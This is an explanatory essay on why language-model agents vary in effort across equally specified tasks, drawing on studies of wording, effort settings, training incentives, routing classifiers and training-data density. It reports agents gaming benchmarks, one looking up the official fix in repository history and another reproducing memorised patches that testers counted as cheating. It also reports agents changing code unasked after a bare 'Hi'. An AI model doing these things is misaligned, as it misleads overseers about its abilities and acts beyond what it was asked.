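# Why language model agents invest unequal effort across equally specified tasks

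## What unequal effort is and how it is measured

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reasons about a task, calls tools such as a web search or a code interpreter, reads the results, and repeats this until it decides to stop. Companies and researchers use these agents to write reports, repair software and run experiments. Because the agent decides when it has done enough, how much work it does can vary greatly between tasks, even when every task comes with the same instructions, tools and budget.

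A research agent might be given two topics with the same instruction, "write a sourced report on the following topic", which doesn't call for more work on either one. On the first topic, it might work for an hour, open forty pages, and return a long report that weighs conflicting evidence. On the second, it might run two searches, open none of the results, and return a page of generalities after three minutes.

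That pair is made up, but real research agents do search thinly and stop early. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents 100 research tasks and took each agent through the same six stages, from a first idea to a review of its own report. The average run took 92.3 steps. The researchers found thin search coverage in 54.9% of the 800 runs, and they also list early stopping as a failure pattern. Each agent attempted each task only once, so we cannot tell from the data whether an agent regularly puts less effort into a particular subject or whether a single run went badly. The researchers also set fixed limits on time and tokens, and they cannot rule out that these limits contributed to early stopping.

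Tasks are equally specified when they have the same instructions, tools, budget and grading, and differ only in subject. Effort is the work an agent does on a task. Both "effort" and "motivation" describe behaviour that an observer can count, and neither implies anything about inner experience.

### Where an agent decides how much to do

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and either requests a tool call or produces a final message. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If it produces a message with no tool call, the harness returns control to the user. The basic loop does not separately test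 whether the task is complete.

Effort therefore depends on choices the model makes on every pass. It first decides how long to reason before acting. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Steering thinking* describes a model that determines for each request whether to think and how much. The model then decides whether to act again or finish. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines three actions for a research agent: search the web, fetch a page, or stop. The agent can choose to stop at any time.

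Developers offer some control over these choices through an effort setting. According to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), Anthropic's setting governs how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, how far it goes before checking in with the user, and how certain it must be before it considers the task done. The model receives the setting with the prompt and learned in training how to behave at each level. The setting influences how many tokens the model uses but does not cap them. The model applies the same standard of thoroughness to each task as it understands it, so two tasks at the same setting can still receive very different amounts of work.

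A harness can also take the decision to stop away from the model. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), the agent tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after a single shallow pass. An outer loop then refused the stop and demanded more, and the search carried on past the point where the agent would have ended it. The agent was plainly able to continue. (In one of the logged runs the extra pass ended with the baseline still in place, so the added effort did not buy a better candidate.)

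### The measures, and how they disagree

The most common measure of effort is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Input and output tokens should be counted separately because the harness sends the whole growing history back to the model on every pass, which makes most of the tokens input. In 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on coding tasks, output made up 2.7% of the tokens processed but 51.1% of the cost (Smékal, 2026, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*). A total token count therefore mostly measures re-reading. Output tokens are closer to what people mean by work, since they contain the model's reasoning and actions.

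In most research, a turn is one pass through the agent's loop. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls, so a turn count means little unless the term is defined. Counting tool calls shows how many actions an agent took, but not how much each accomplished. Clock time is easy to record, but slow servers and slow tools inflate it. For a research agent, the number of sources opened is probably the closest measure of how much it read.

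Unlike the counts, blind-judged quality measures the result. Graders score the finished report without knowing which run or condition produced it. Researchers need both measures because an agent can use many tokens without improving its work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software bugs. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run of a bug to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

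Within one model and one kind of task the measures tend to move together. In Smékal's solved runs, turns and cost correlated at 0.953 (both on a logarithmic scale). Research tasks leave more room for them to part ways. Suppose an agent writes one report on tidal power and one on peat fires, with these invented figures:

| | Tidal power | Peat fires |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 24,000 | 10,000 |
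| Tool calls | 12 | 26 |
| Pages opened | 3 | 15 |
| Minutes | 9 | 11 |
| Blind quality score, out of 10 | 6 | 8 |

The agent produced 2.4 times as many output tokens on tidal power as on peat fires, but it opened five times as many pages on peat fires. It may have reasoned at length from memory about tidal power and looked things up for peat fires. A researcher who logged only tokens would conclude that the agent worked harder on tidal power, and one who logged only pages would conclude the opposite.

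Measures of effort conflict in the same way for real agents. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses in 36 runs. The agent with an Anthropic model cited an average of 35 sources per report and wrote from the search results alone, without opening any of the pages. The agent with an OpenAI model cited an average of seven, but it opened documents and searched inside them. The Anthropic agent therefore looks five times as thorough when measured by citations, but less thorough than the OpenAI agent when measured by pages opened. The two agents ran with different tools and effort settings, so these results cannot be used to rank the models. They do show that a claim of unequal effort should rest on more than one measure.

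### Effort, ability, required work and chance

A thin report is weak evidence of low effort, because three other things can produce one.

An agent may fail a task because it lacks the ability. Hallie suggests that users check the record of the run to tell whether the model "did not try hard enough" or "did not know enough". A model that skipped a file or never ran the tests did not try hard enough. A model that had all the context, clearly tried and still got it wrong needs to be replaced with a more capable one. This rule of thumb works for programmers but less well for researchers, since a model may also skip a file because it does not know where to look.

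Some topics may need less work than others. Required work is the least effort with which a given model can complete a given task to the standard asked. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) measures it for questions with a known answer. The method splits a model's reasoning into steps, forces the model to answer after each step, and finds the earliest point at which the answer is right. The paper defines the question's difficulty for that model as the amount of reasoning up to that point. This difficulty can vary between models, and the length of the full reasoning is a poor guide to it. An open-ended report has no such point, so researchers have to estimate its required work indirectly.

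Human judgements of difficulty match agents' token use only loosely. Professional developers had sorted the 500 bugs used by Bai and colleagues by estimated repair time, and the Kendall rank correlation between these ratings and the agents' token use was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the bugs rated at under fifteen minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour.

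Equally specified tasks can require different amounts of work. A template that asks for "the main evidence, with sources" takes little work to fill in for a topic with one good review article, and a great deal for a topic whose evidence is scattered across court filings in four languages. An agent that spent exactly an hour on each would waste time on the easy topic or skimp on the hard one. A competent agent should therefore show some inequality in effort, as a human researcher would.

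The work a task requires also depends on what the prompt supplies. When Smékal cut the full specification of each bug to a short description of what a user needs, spending rose by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one bug, with no credible change in how often the agent succeeded. When he told the agent the solution and asked it only to apply it, the cost fell to between 5% and 19% of the original. Templates that look equal can differ in this way if one topic's name happens to tell the agent where to look and another's does not.

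Effort also varies by chance, because models pick their words partly at random and a small difference early in a run can send the agent down a different path. In Smékal's data, identical reruns typically had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, which means that roughly two thirds of runs fall within a factor of 1.34 of the median in either direction. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times, and the largest run typically used about 2.5 times the input tokens of the smallest. Bai and colleagues, with four runs per task, found a ratio of about two. These figures come from different models and tasks but are consistent with one another. If runs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with Smékal's spread, the expected ratio of largest to smallest is about 1.8 for four runs and 2.5 for ten. On the same assumption, two runs under identical conditions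 would differ by a factor of more than 2.25 about one time in twenty.

The tails look heavier than that curve's. In Bai and colleagues, the most extreme pair of runs on one task differed by a factor of 30. *TokenCast* (2026), which repeated 48 tasks eight or sixteen times with GPT-5.4, also reports wide spreads on all four of its benchmarks. So if one report takes an hour and another takes three minutes, the gap might still be a fluke unless it recurs over ten runs of each topic.

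### What remains to be explained

Putting these parts together gives a simple accounting identity:

effort = required work + topic effect + wording effect + random variation

Required work is the work this model must do to complete the task. The wording effect is any difference caused by phrasing, order or format that would disappear if someone rewrote the prompt with the same content. Random variation is the difference between identical reruns. The topic effect, which is the part that needs explaining, is any effort the subject itself adds to or removes from the required work. It can be negative, as when an agent quits before meeting the standard asked, or positive, as when it keeps polishing a report that was already good enough.

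The influences on effort tend to multiply, so the sum makes most sense with every term as a logarithm, or equivalently as a product of ratios. Suppose the hour-long report took twenty times as long as the three-minute one. If the harder topic needed five times the work, its wording added a factor of 1.25, and luck added a factor of 1.6, then together these explain a factor of ten. That leaves a twofold topic effect, which is much smaller than the raw gap but still worth explaining.

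Required work and the topic effect are hard to separate because both depend on the task's subject. Rerunning a task averages out chance, and rewording it exposes the wording effect, but neither step distinguishes the work a topic requires from the effort the agent is disposed to give it. Smékal modelled the logarithm of cost as a level for each task plus a pattern, shared across tasks, for each specification and effort setting. With the pattern alone, his forecasts for a new task were off by a median of 161%. A single trial run, which fixed the task's level, cut the error to 36%. Much of the variation in cost therefore comes from the level of the individual task, which combines required work and the topic effect. Separating the two requires an outside estimate of what the model could have done.

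### Goal-directedness: how much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to get such an estimate. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". To measure it, they test a model on the separate parts of a task, work out how well it would do on the whole if it brought the same skill to every part, and compare that with how well it actually does. In symbols:

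$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here R is the score on the task and E is its average. The policy π is the model's actual behaviour, π₀ picks actions at random, and π\*_c is the best behaviour open to an agent with the model's ability c. A value of 1 means that the model used all its ability, 0 means that it performed at chance level, and a negative value means that it did worse than chance. A value above 1 suggests that the researchers misjudged the model's ability.

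The tasks take place in a text world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading carries a random error of about 10%. In Information Gathering, it has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Two blocks picked at random give 15 cm on average, and with four blocks on the table perfect knowledge gives 17 cm. If a model's measuring skill should bring it to 16.8 cm and its towers average 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.2 divided by 1.8, or 0.67. (The last two heights are invented for illustration.)

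In the Cognitive Effort task, the model receives the block heights and must divide all the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In Plan and Execute, it must also build the towers, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance that an unrelated Wikipedia passage interrupts. The Combined task again withholds the heights, so the model has to measure, plan and build. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how well models could estimate the height of one block, list arrangements, evaluate them, pick the best and build a prescribed one. For the tower task, they then took the errors a model had made when it only had to estimate heights, added them to the true heights, chose the two blocks that now appeared tallest, and recorded the resulting tower. They used ten thousand such simulations to estimate the score the model could have reached.

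The experiments covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 random seeds for each task. Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure. The shortfall often came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most models then built suboptimal towers, which suggests that their rough height estimates were not good enough to choose the right blocks. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measures each block once, remarks that it should probably take several readings, and proceeds without them.

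Context length is not the main cause of the drop, although models often do worse as the text before them grows. The researchers gave the Gemini models the parts one at a time in a single conversation, so that the context was at least as long as in the full task. The models still generally did better than when they organised the same work themselves, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

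The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks. The order also held, with a few exceptions among the Gemini models, on two other tests of persistence, which measured how far a model rebuilds a collapsed tower and how many readings it takes before it commits to a height. Changing the prompt had only a moderate effect in a test of one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on one task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, most clearly with five blocks, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its measuring skill allowed.

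The method assumes that a small task needs less persistence than a large one, and that the model understands how the parts combine. The logs mostly support the second assumption, although in three of the four tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The models tested are now old, and reasoning models were excluded because they kept inventing the environment's replies. The size of the shortfall in current agents is an open question.

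The drop in measuring is the useful result for studying unequal effort across topics, because it shows one model doing less of the same work in a different setting, with its ability known. The stable ranking also matters, because it shows that models differ in their general level of effort, so topics have to be compared within one model. But Everitt and colleagues used only tasks about blocks, so their figures don't show whether a model that slackens on one topic would slacken equally on another.

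### The rival explanations

There are five proposed explanations for unequal effort. The first is that small differences in wording, settings or the routing of requests make equal tasks unequal, regardless of subject. The second is that agents dig deeper on subjects with higher training-data density, meaning more text and practice in training, because they have more to start from. The third is that agents respond to perceived tractability and may stop early where further work looks unlikely to succeed. The fourth is self-relevance, meaning that agents do more or less work on a task because it concerns the model itself, its developer or AI systems in general. The fifth is that models have preferences among tasks, which researchers can infer from their choices, and work harder on the tasks they prefer.

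## The case that wording, settings and routing cause the differences

The simplest explanation for unequal effort is that the tasks only looked equal. Two tasks can share a template and still reach the model as different requests if the wording, settings or routing changes along with the topic. If that explains the gap in effort, the agent prefers neither topic, and removing the difference will close the gap.

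One possible cause is an ambiguous topic name. "Mercury" could mean a planet, a metal, a god or a make of car, whereas "tidal power" refers to one field of engineering. An agent that picks the wrong meaning may find little and stop. An example in the prompt can also suit one topic but mislead the agent on another. *I Put One Example in a Prompt*, a post on the blog wshoffner.dev, describes ten runs in which a programmer let an agent explore a code repository. The agent requested 39 directory listings and 31 source files but never opened a document, not even the guide the programmer had written for it. The programmer blames a single example in the prompt.

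Order matters if the agent works through several topics in one conversation, since later topics follow a longer history and may have less of the budget left. A limit that applies to every topic can still affect only some of them, because ten minutes of searching covers more pages when they load quickly.

Tools can also treat some material differently. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), agents reviewed 465 proposed code changes with tools that mostly capped output by lines rather than characters. One session took in 1.8 million input tokens, between a hundred and a thousand times as many as a normal session on a similar change, and nothing in its record marked it as unusual. Measuring effort in tokens would have suggested that the agent worked extraordinarily hard on that change.

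### How much wording can change

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, ran the largest test of wording. They gave 24 small coding tasks to six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They used two harnesses, the lightweight PI.DEV and Anthropic's Claude Code, preregistered their hypotheses and measures, and collected 4,644 valid runs. Each task had a precise baseline prompt. In one task, a function returns the discount amount instead of the discounted price. The prompt specifies the file to change, the required result and the test command, and includes an instruction to stop when the tests pass. The researchers then added a sentence or two to the prompts without changing the tasks.

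One addition to the prompt asked the agent to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best. On eight tasks that the researchers had held back for confirmation, it multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4, depending on the model. The extra reasoning did not raise the success rate, which across all the paired comparisons was 96.5% with the baseline prompt and 95.2% with the addition. Agents given the addition typically considered three or four more approaches, worked out about three that they then dropped, and implemented one.

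Telling the agent to think very deeply multiplied reasoning by 1.6 to 2.2 on the five open models that received this prompt in the confirmation round. Another language model then labelled the reasoning without knowing which prompt had produced it. It found no more hypotheses, evidence or checks in the longer text than in the shorter. (Such labels are rough, and different labelling models often disagreed, though less so on the labels that mattered most to the hypotheses.)

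Prompt length alone had almost no effect on how much the agents reasoned. When Weinberger and Hozez restated the requirements at length, the amount of reasoning stayed the same. Adding a rambling paragraph about office politics increased it by 3%. A false hint about the bug's location multiplied it by 2.6, because the agents reasoned their way around the hint before editing anything. Agents therefore respond when the wording of a prompt creates work or raises doubts, and largely ignore padding.

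A follow-up with three models tested whether the effects depended on exact phrasing. For each main instruction, all four paraphrases increased reasoning on every model, but by different amounts. A terse request for several approaches tripled reasoning and a wordy one multiplied it by 6.7, so two prompts that a person would call equivalent can differ in their effect by a factor of about 2.2. Placing the request at the start of the prompt multiplied reasoning by 5.2, slightly more than the 4.3 from placing it at the end.

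These results offer a plausible explanation for unequal effort in a pipeline whose owner believes it treats all topics alike. Someone who knows one topic well may add "weigh the competing theories" to its description but give only the name of a less familiar topic. The added phrase is a request for several approaches, so the agent will reason at greater length about the first topic, regardless of its subject.

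### How wording changes tool use

Extra reasoning and extra tool use come from different instructions. An agent compares approaches almost entirely in its reasoning. In Weinberger and Hozez's data, runs with one discarded approach had 1.9 times the median cost of runs with none, but the median number of tool calls rose only from seven to eight.

A demand for certainty has a different effect. The researchers told agents to re-verify the change repeatedly until they were certain "beyond any doubt". The agents then made a median of 1.75 more tool calls after the visible tests had already passed, ran one more test and took four seconds longer. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a successful test suite six times. Success again stayed about the same. The same labelling model counted how often each run rechecked something that the agent had already established:

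| Needless rechecks | Runs | Median tool calls | Median cost, relative to runs with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,585 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 835 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 168 | 9 | 2.4 |
| 3 or more | 213 | 15 | 18.3 |

The last row needs some caution because the table compares different runs, not the same task under two prompts. Six more tool calls can't easily raise the cost from 2.4 to 18, so the runs with the most rechecks probably differ in other ways too. For example, more of them may have used the more expensive harness.

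Counting only tool calls will therefore miss most of the effect of asking for several approaches. The same sentence also affects models differently. With Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, the demand for certainty multiplied output tokens by 4.1 (95% interval 1.4 to 8.6), while the instruction to think deeply raised them by about a quarter.

### What the harness adds

The choice of harness had a larger effect than any wording that Weinberger and Hozez tried. With the same model, task and prompt, Claude Code took two to seven times as many turns as PI.DEV and cost five to thirty times as much per solved task, with similar success. About half of Claude Code's tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% of PI.DEV's. A harness also changes how much effect a prompt has. The instruction to read the whole repository first had a 4- to 4.8-fold effect under Claude Code, but only a 1.1- to 2.4-fold effect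 under PI.DEV.

A harness can distort a comparison of topics if it fails on only some tasks. To run open models in Claude Code, the researchers needed a gateway, software that translates between the formats of the harness and the model. In one configuration, three of the six models returned nothing after a tool result because the gateway had not passed their earlier reasoning back to them. In another, the gateway silently removed all 24 tools. Without a recording of the traffic, either fault looks like a failure of the model. The first fault would also affect topics unevenly, because the model could still cover some topics well from memory, but would stop after the first search on topics that needed one.

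Several failed baseline runs barely started, with only 18 to 40 tokens of reasoning and no visible cause. Most of the tasks that seemed hard had failed by chance. Eight of the 22 failures on those tasks were near-empty runs or timeouts. When the researchers used one batch of runs to identify hard tasks and a separate batch to retest them, the "hard" tasks had a success rate of 98.3%. A three-minute report on peat fires could be another run that barely started by chance.

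### Effort settings

Two runs with identical wording can also differ because of the effort setting a developer chooses. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, October 2026) varied this setting for eight models on four benchmarks while keeping the tasks and prompts fixed. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The increases were often smaller for agents. Running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at the extra-high setting cost 2.5 times as much as at the low one on command-line tasks, and 4.5 times as much on software repairs, where the number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4.

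Turning reasoning off did not reliably reduce the work either. In one comparison, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 with it on low. It cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off, because every call processed its history again.

The setting also changed what the agents did. In the software repair benchmark, the repository's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at the low setting and on 75% at extra-high. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted network access, and the model's success at the extra-high setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Part of what looked like harder work was a more determined search for the answer. Agents also checked their work more at higher settings, including on tasks that they solved at both ends of the scale. (Each agent attempted each of the 44 repair tasks only once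 per setting, so the exact percentages are uncertain.)

A setting can change the gap in effort between two topics, even when both topics use the same one, because it multiplies the work by different factors for different kinds of task. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from low to extra-high multiplied its work by 2.5 on command-line tasks and by 4.5 on software repairs, so the same move would widen or narrow the gap between them by a factor of 1.8.

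The setting may also differ between topics unintentionally, for instance when a product chooses it based on the request. Sun and colleagues showed models a task description and the available levels, and asked each model for the lowest level at which it would still solve the task. The models' choices were not consistently better than assigning levels at random. Starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest after a failed check worked better, but research reports rarely come with an automatic check. A system that has to guess from a topic's name how much work it needs may choose almost arbitrarily.

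### Default effort from training

At any setting, some of what agents do comes from habits learned in training. In tests by the software company Quesma, some coding agents that received only the word "Hi" inspected the repository, ran the application and changed the code. One agent made 33 tool calls in a single run.

Reinforcement learning can create such defaults even when nobody rewards length. The model writes several answers to each training problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. One common method spreads an answer's credit evenly over its tokens. If a correct answer gets a credit of 1, each token gets 0.01 in a 100-token answer but 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so training reinforces the short answer more strongly. A wrong answer gets negative credit, and a long answer dilutes that penalty. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the preference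 for short correct answers and reports that answers became shorter on problems the model could solve and longer on those it could not. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models on small sets of competition problems that they initially solved 16% to 38% of the time, and found that answers shortened as accuracy improved.

Other methods weight every token equally, so a long answer counts for more in total. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which scaled up such training to a trillion-parameter model, describes a "length inertia" in which answers kept growing, even on problems the model had already solved. Training with a 32,000-token limit produced answers nearly twice as long as training with a 16,000-token limit, for little extra reward. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that the habit of long reasoning also spread from hard problems to easy ones. When every attempt at a problem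 succeeds, no attempt scores above the others, and the problem stops influencing the training. Only the harder problems still shape the model, which learns from them to reason at length on all problems.

Developers also reward or penalise length on purpose. Sun and colleagues describe how the makers of Kimi K3 penalised runs that exceeded a token budget for each problem, which included tool-call arguments. The makers of Inkling penalised each token, by an amount that varied with the effort level. *Think Right* (2025) sorts problems by difficulty and gives a bonus for suitable length only to correct answers. If the budgets or difficulty ratings allowed more tokens for one subject than another, a model could learn to work longer on it. These incentives can also have unintended effects. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a reward for short reasoning at first shortened the reasoning of a small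 Qwen model, but later its wrong answers grew longer and raised the average length again. Rewards for long reasoning were accompanied by more repetition.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how training's effect varies by type of task. The researchers trained copies of one small model with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were maths problems, questions from many fields, open-ended chat requests or a mixture. Some copies earned a reward when their final answer matched a known one, and others when a reward model trained on human preferences rated the whole answer highly. After training, the copies wrote maths answers of about the same length, but their median answers to open-ended requests ranged from 400 to 729 tokens. Among copies trained with the reward model, those with more open-ended training prompts wrote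 longer replies. A developer's training choices can therefore nearly double the length of answers to one type of task while barely changing the length of answers to another.

Chance in training also affects answer length. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), five copies of a small model went through the same standard training and differed only in the random seed for the data. Their average answer length ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens.

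Most of this evidence concerns single answers from models without tools, and nobody knows how well it applies to an agent that searches for an hour. It also concerns differences between types of task, so it could explain why an agent writes briefly about a sum and at length about a holiday plan. Reports on tidal power and peat fires are the same type of task, so training incentives can cause unequal effort on them only if the model has learned to treat their subjects as different types.

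### Routing by topic

A provider may also send some topics to a different model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that screened requests for possible misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. If a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and acknowledged that they would flag some harmless requests, but said they affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

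The switches behind that average were spread unevenly across subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected figures from outside testers. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in a general index, and that most of the affected tasks were science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, about 35% of tasks triggered the safeguards. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures count test items, not ordinary sessions, and tests contain more hard science than most people's work does. Still, a user who asked about both virology and geology could have received answers from a different model for each.

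Such a user might well conclude that the agent disliked virology, because the prompt and the displayed model name were the same but one report was weaker. Anthropic did inform users of a switch, but Claude Code put the notice in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so anyone collecting finished reports from an automated pipeline could easily miss it. Developers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API got a refusal instead of an answer unless they had turned on the fallback. If a harness treated that refusal as the end of the run, it would leave a blank or half-finished report after a minute or two, just as it would if the agent had given up.

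On Agents' Last Exam, the agent passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The two groups contain different tasks, so the switch to Opus 4.8 may not account for the whole difference. Pass rates also don't measure effort, so they don't show whether Opus 4.8 searches less or stops sooner than Fable 5 on the same topic.

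According to Anthropic's help page for its later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the checks also cover memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can cause the agent to switch models. One model might start a report on a historical epidemic and another might finish it because of a page that the agent opened halfway through.

Routing rules also change over time. In August 2026, Anthropic described a system that sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1, released in September, had 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. Anthropic's help page still advised against using it for professional biology research. Models can change under the same name. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5, then re-released it with added safeguards. Mercor, a company that publishes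 agent benchmarks, tested both versions on software engineering. The re-released version scored 2 percentage points lower on integrating software and more than 19 points lower on diagnosing faults from monitoring data.

Routing is the easiest of these causes to rule out. Anthropic's API labels refusals and, in the company's example, includes a category such as "cyber". Researchers who record these labels and which model produced each answer can exclude the affected runs.

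### When only the subject changes

This evidence shows that wording, settings and routing can produce large gaps in effort, but not that they produce the gaps between topics. Weinberger and Hozez divided the amount of reasoning in each run by the baseline for the same task, and Sun and colleagues compared costs on the same set of tasks at each setting. This is the right way to isolate the effect of a prompt or a setting, but it removes the differences between tasks that need explaining here.

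Effort can vary a great deal between tasks even at the same setting. In Weinberger and Hozez's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 at the low setting averaged 6 turns and almost no reasoning on a set of small tasks, but 34.8 turns and about 4,000 tokens of reasoning on difficult repairs in real software projects. It also tended to do more work when the known fix touched more files, which suggests that the harder tasks required much of the extra work. Claude Opus 5 showed little of this tendency. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* found that a code quality score predicted how many tokens an agent used to review the code.

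Suppose two prompts consist only of "write a sourced report on" followed by a topic, and only the topic differs. Restated requirements and irrelevant paragraphs had little effect, so the change in wording alone should hardly matter. If the agent's effort still changes, the cause is probably how the model or a classifier interprets the topic. Once the classifier is ruled out, the explanation has to involve the model's knowledge of the subject, its expectations about it or its preferences.

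Defenders of the pipeline explanation have one good reply, which is that identical instructions can affect topics differently. Weinberger and Hozez tested a prompt that told agents to work efficiently, make the smallest sufficient change and stop as soon as the acceptance criteria passed. The prompt did no harm on clearly specified tasks. But on a task with an ambiguous specification, agents given this prompt stopped without reading the file that contained the real requirements, and three of five runs failed the hidden tests, compared with none of five with the baseline prompt. A research template that ends with "stop when you have enough evidence" could have a similar effect. The agent would read widely if a topic's disputes appeared in the first search, but stop early if they took more searching to find.

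A researcher can test this reply by removing the stopping rule and seeing whether the gap shrinks. They can also rename the topic, for instance from "tidal power" to "electricity from the tides", and see whether the gap changes. In Weinberger and Hozez's tests, paraphrases of one instruction differed in their average effect by a factor of about 2.2. If that is a fair guide to how much rephrasing can matter, a twentyfold gap between two topics, with the same model and every other word unchanged, needs a larger cause.

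## The case that training-data density causes the differences

If an agent's effort differs twentyfold when only the subject changes, one possible cause is training-data density, since the model may have been trained on far more text about one subject than the other. Tidal power is probably covered in thousands of engineering papers, public consultations and newspaper features, and peat fires probably in fewer. That difference could explain the gap in effort, but density could be used to predict more effort on either subject.

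### How dense coverage could increase effort

Before its first search, the model reasons about the topic, and what it recalls shapes what it looks for. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes how recalling one fact can help a model recall another. A model may have stored where Oasis played its first show and still answer incorrectly if it doesn't reason first. If it first writes down what it remembers of the band's early years in Manchester, it is more likely to recall the stored answer. This should help most with subjects that have many connected facts.

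A model can also use the facts it recalls to choose what to search for. If it recalls the tidal power station on the Rance in France, it can search for how much silt the barrage trapped, what its electricity cost and why so few countries copied it. Such specific searches tend to find better pages than the bare name of a topic. The model's training data also includes many long reports on energy technologies, from which it has learned what a thorough one contains. If its own report lacks a section on wildlife, it can detect the gap and search again.

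The same model might recall little about peat fires except that they smoulder underground. It searches for "peat fires", reads one general page and finds nothing that conflicts with its few expectations. It then stops researching and writes the report because it has no further questions.

### How dense coverage could reduce effort

A model that knows a subject well may also have less to work out. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school maths problems of the same kind with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to solve the next problem step by step, while the second can complete it from habit, which the paper likens to "muscle memory".

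The security company Endor Labs gave Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, 200 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in open-source software. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model reproduced a fix from its training data on 33 of them. On a task from numpy, a Python library for numerical work, the agent read one file and then wrote 34 lines that matched the official fix character for character, including the comments. On another task, its patch cited the vulnerability's catalogue number, which appeared nowhere in the task or the code. Endor Labs then ran the model in a different harness and attributed 28 of 29 confirmed cases of cheating to recall (Endor Labs, *Claude Fable 5 take two*). The later Fable 5.1 had 17 confirmed cases, mostly partial recall (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*).

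Compagna did not compare the length of the recalled runs with that of the others, so these cases illustrate the mechanism but do not measure it. Fable 5 in Claude Code also had more timeouts than any earlier combination on this benchmark. Fifteen runs passed the 40-minute limit, probably because of long reasoning.

It is also hard to tell how common recall is. *PatchBench* (2026) shows a patch by OpenAI's Codex that added the same check in the same place as the official fix but worded its error messages differently, so comparing the text alone would miss the resemblance. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little sign of verbatim copying in agents' successful patches on its tasks.

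The two mechanisms affect different terms of the accounting identity. Knowing the answer reduces the work required, so a short run that ends in a correct fix doesn't show a lack of effort. An agent that can't think of more questions about peat fires may stop before it has done the required work, and that shortfall is a topic effect.

### From accuracy to effort

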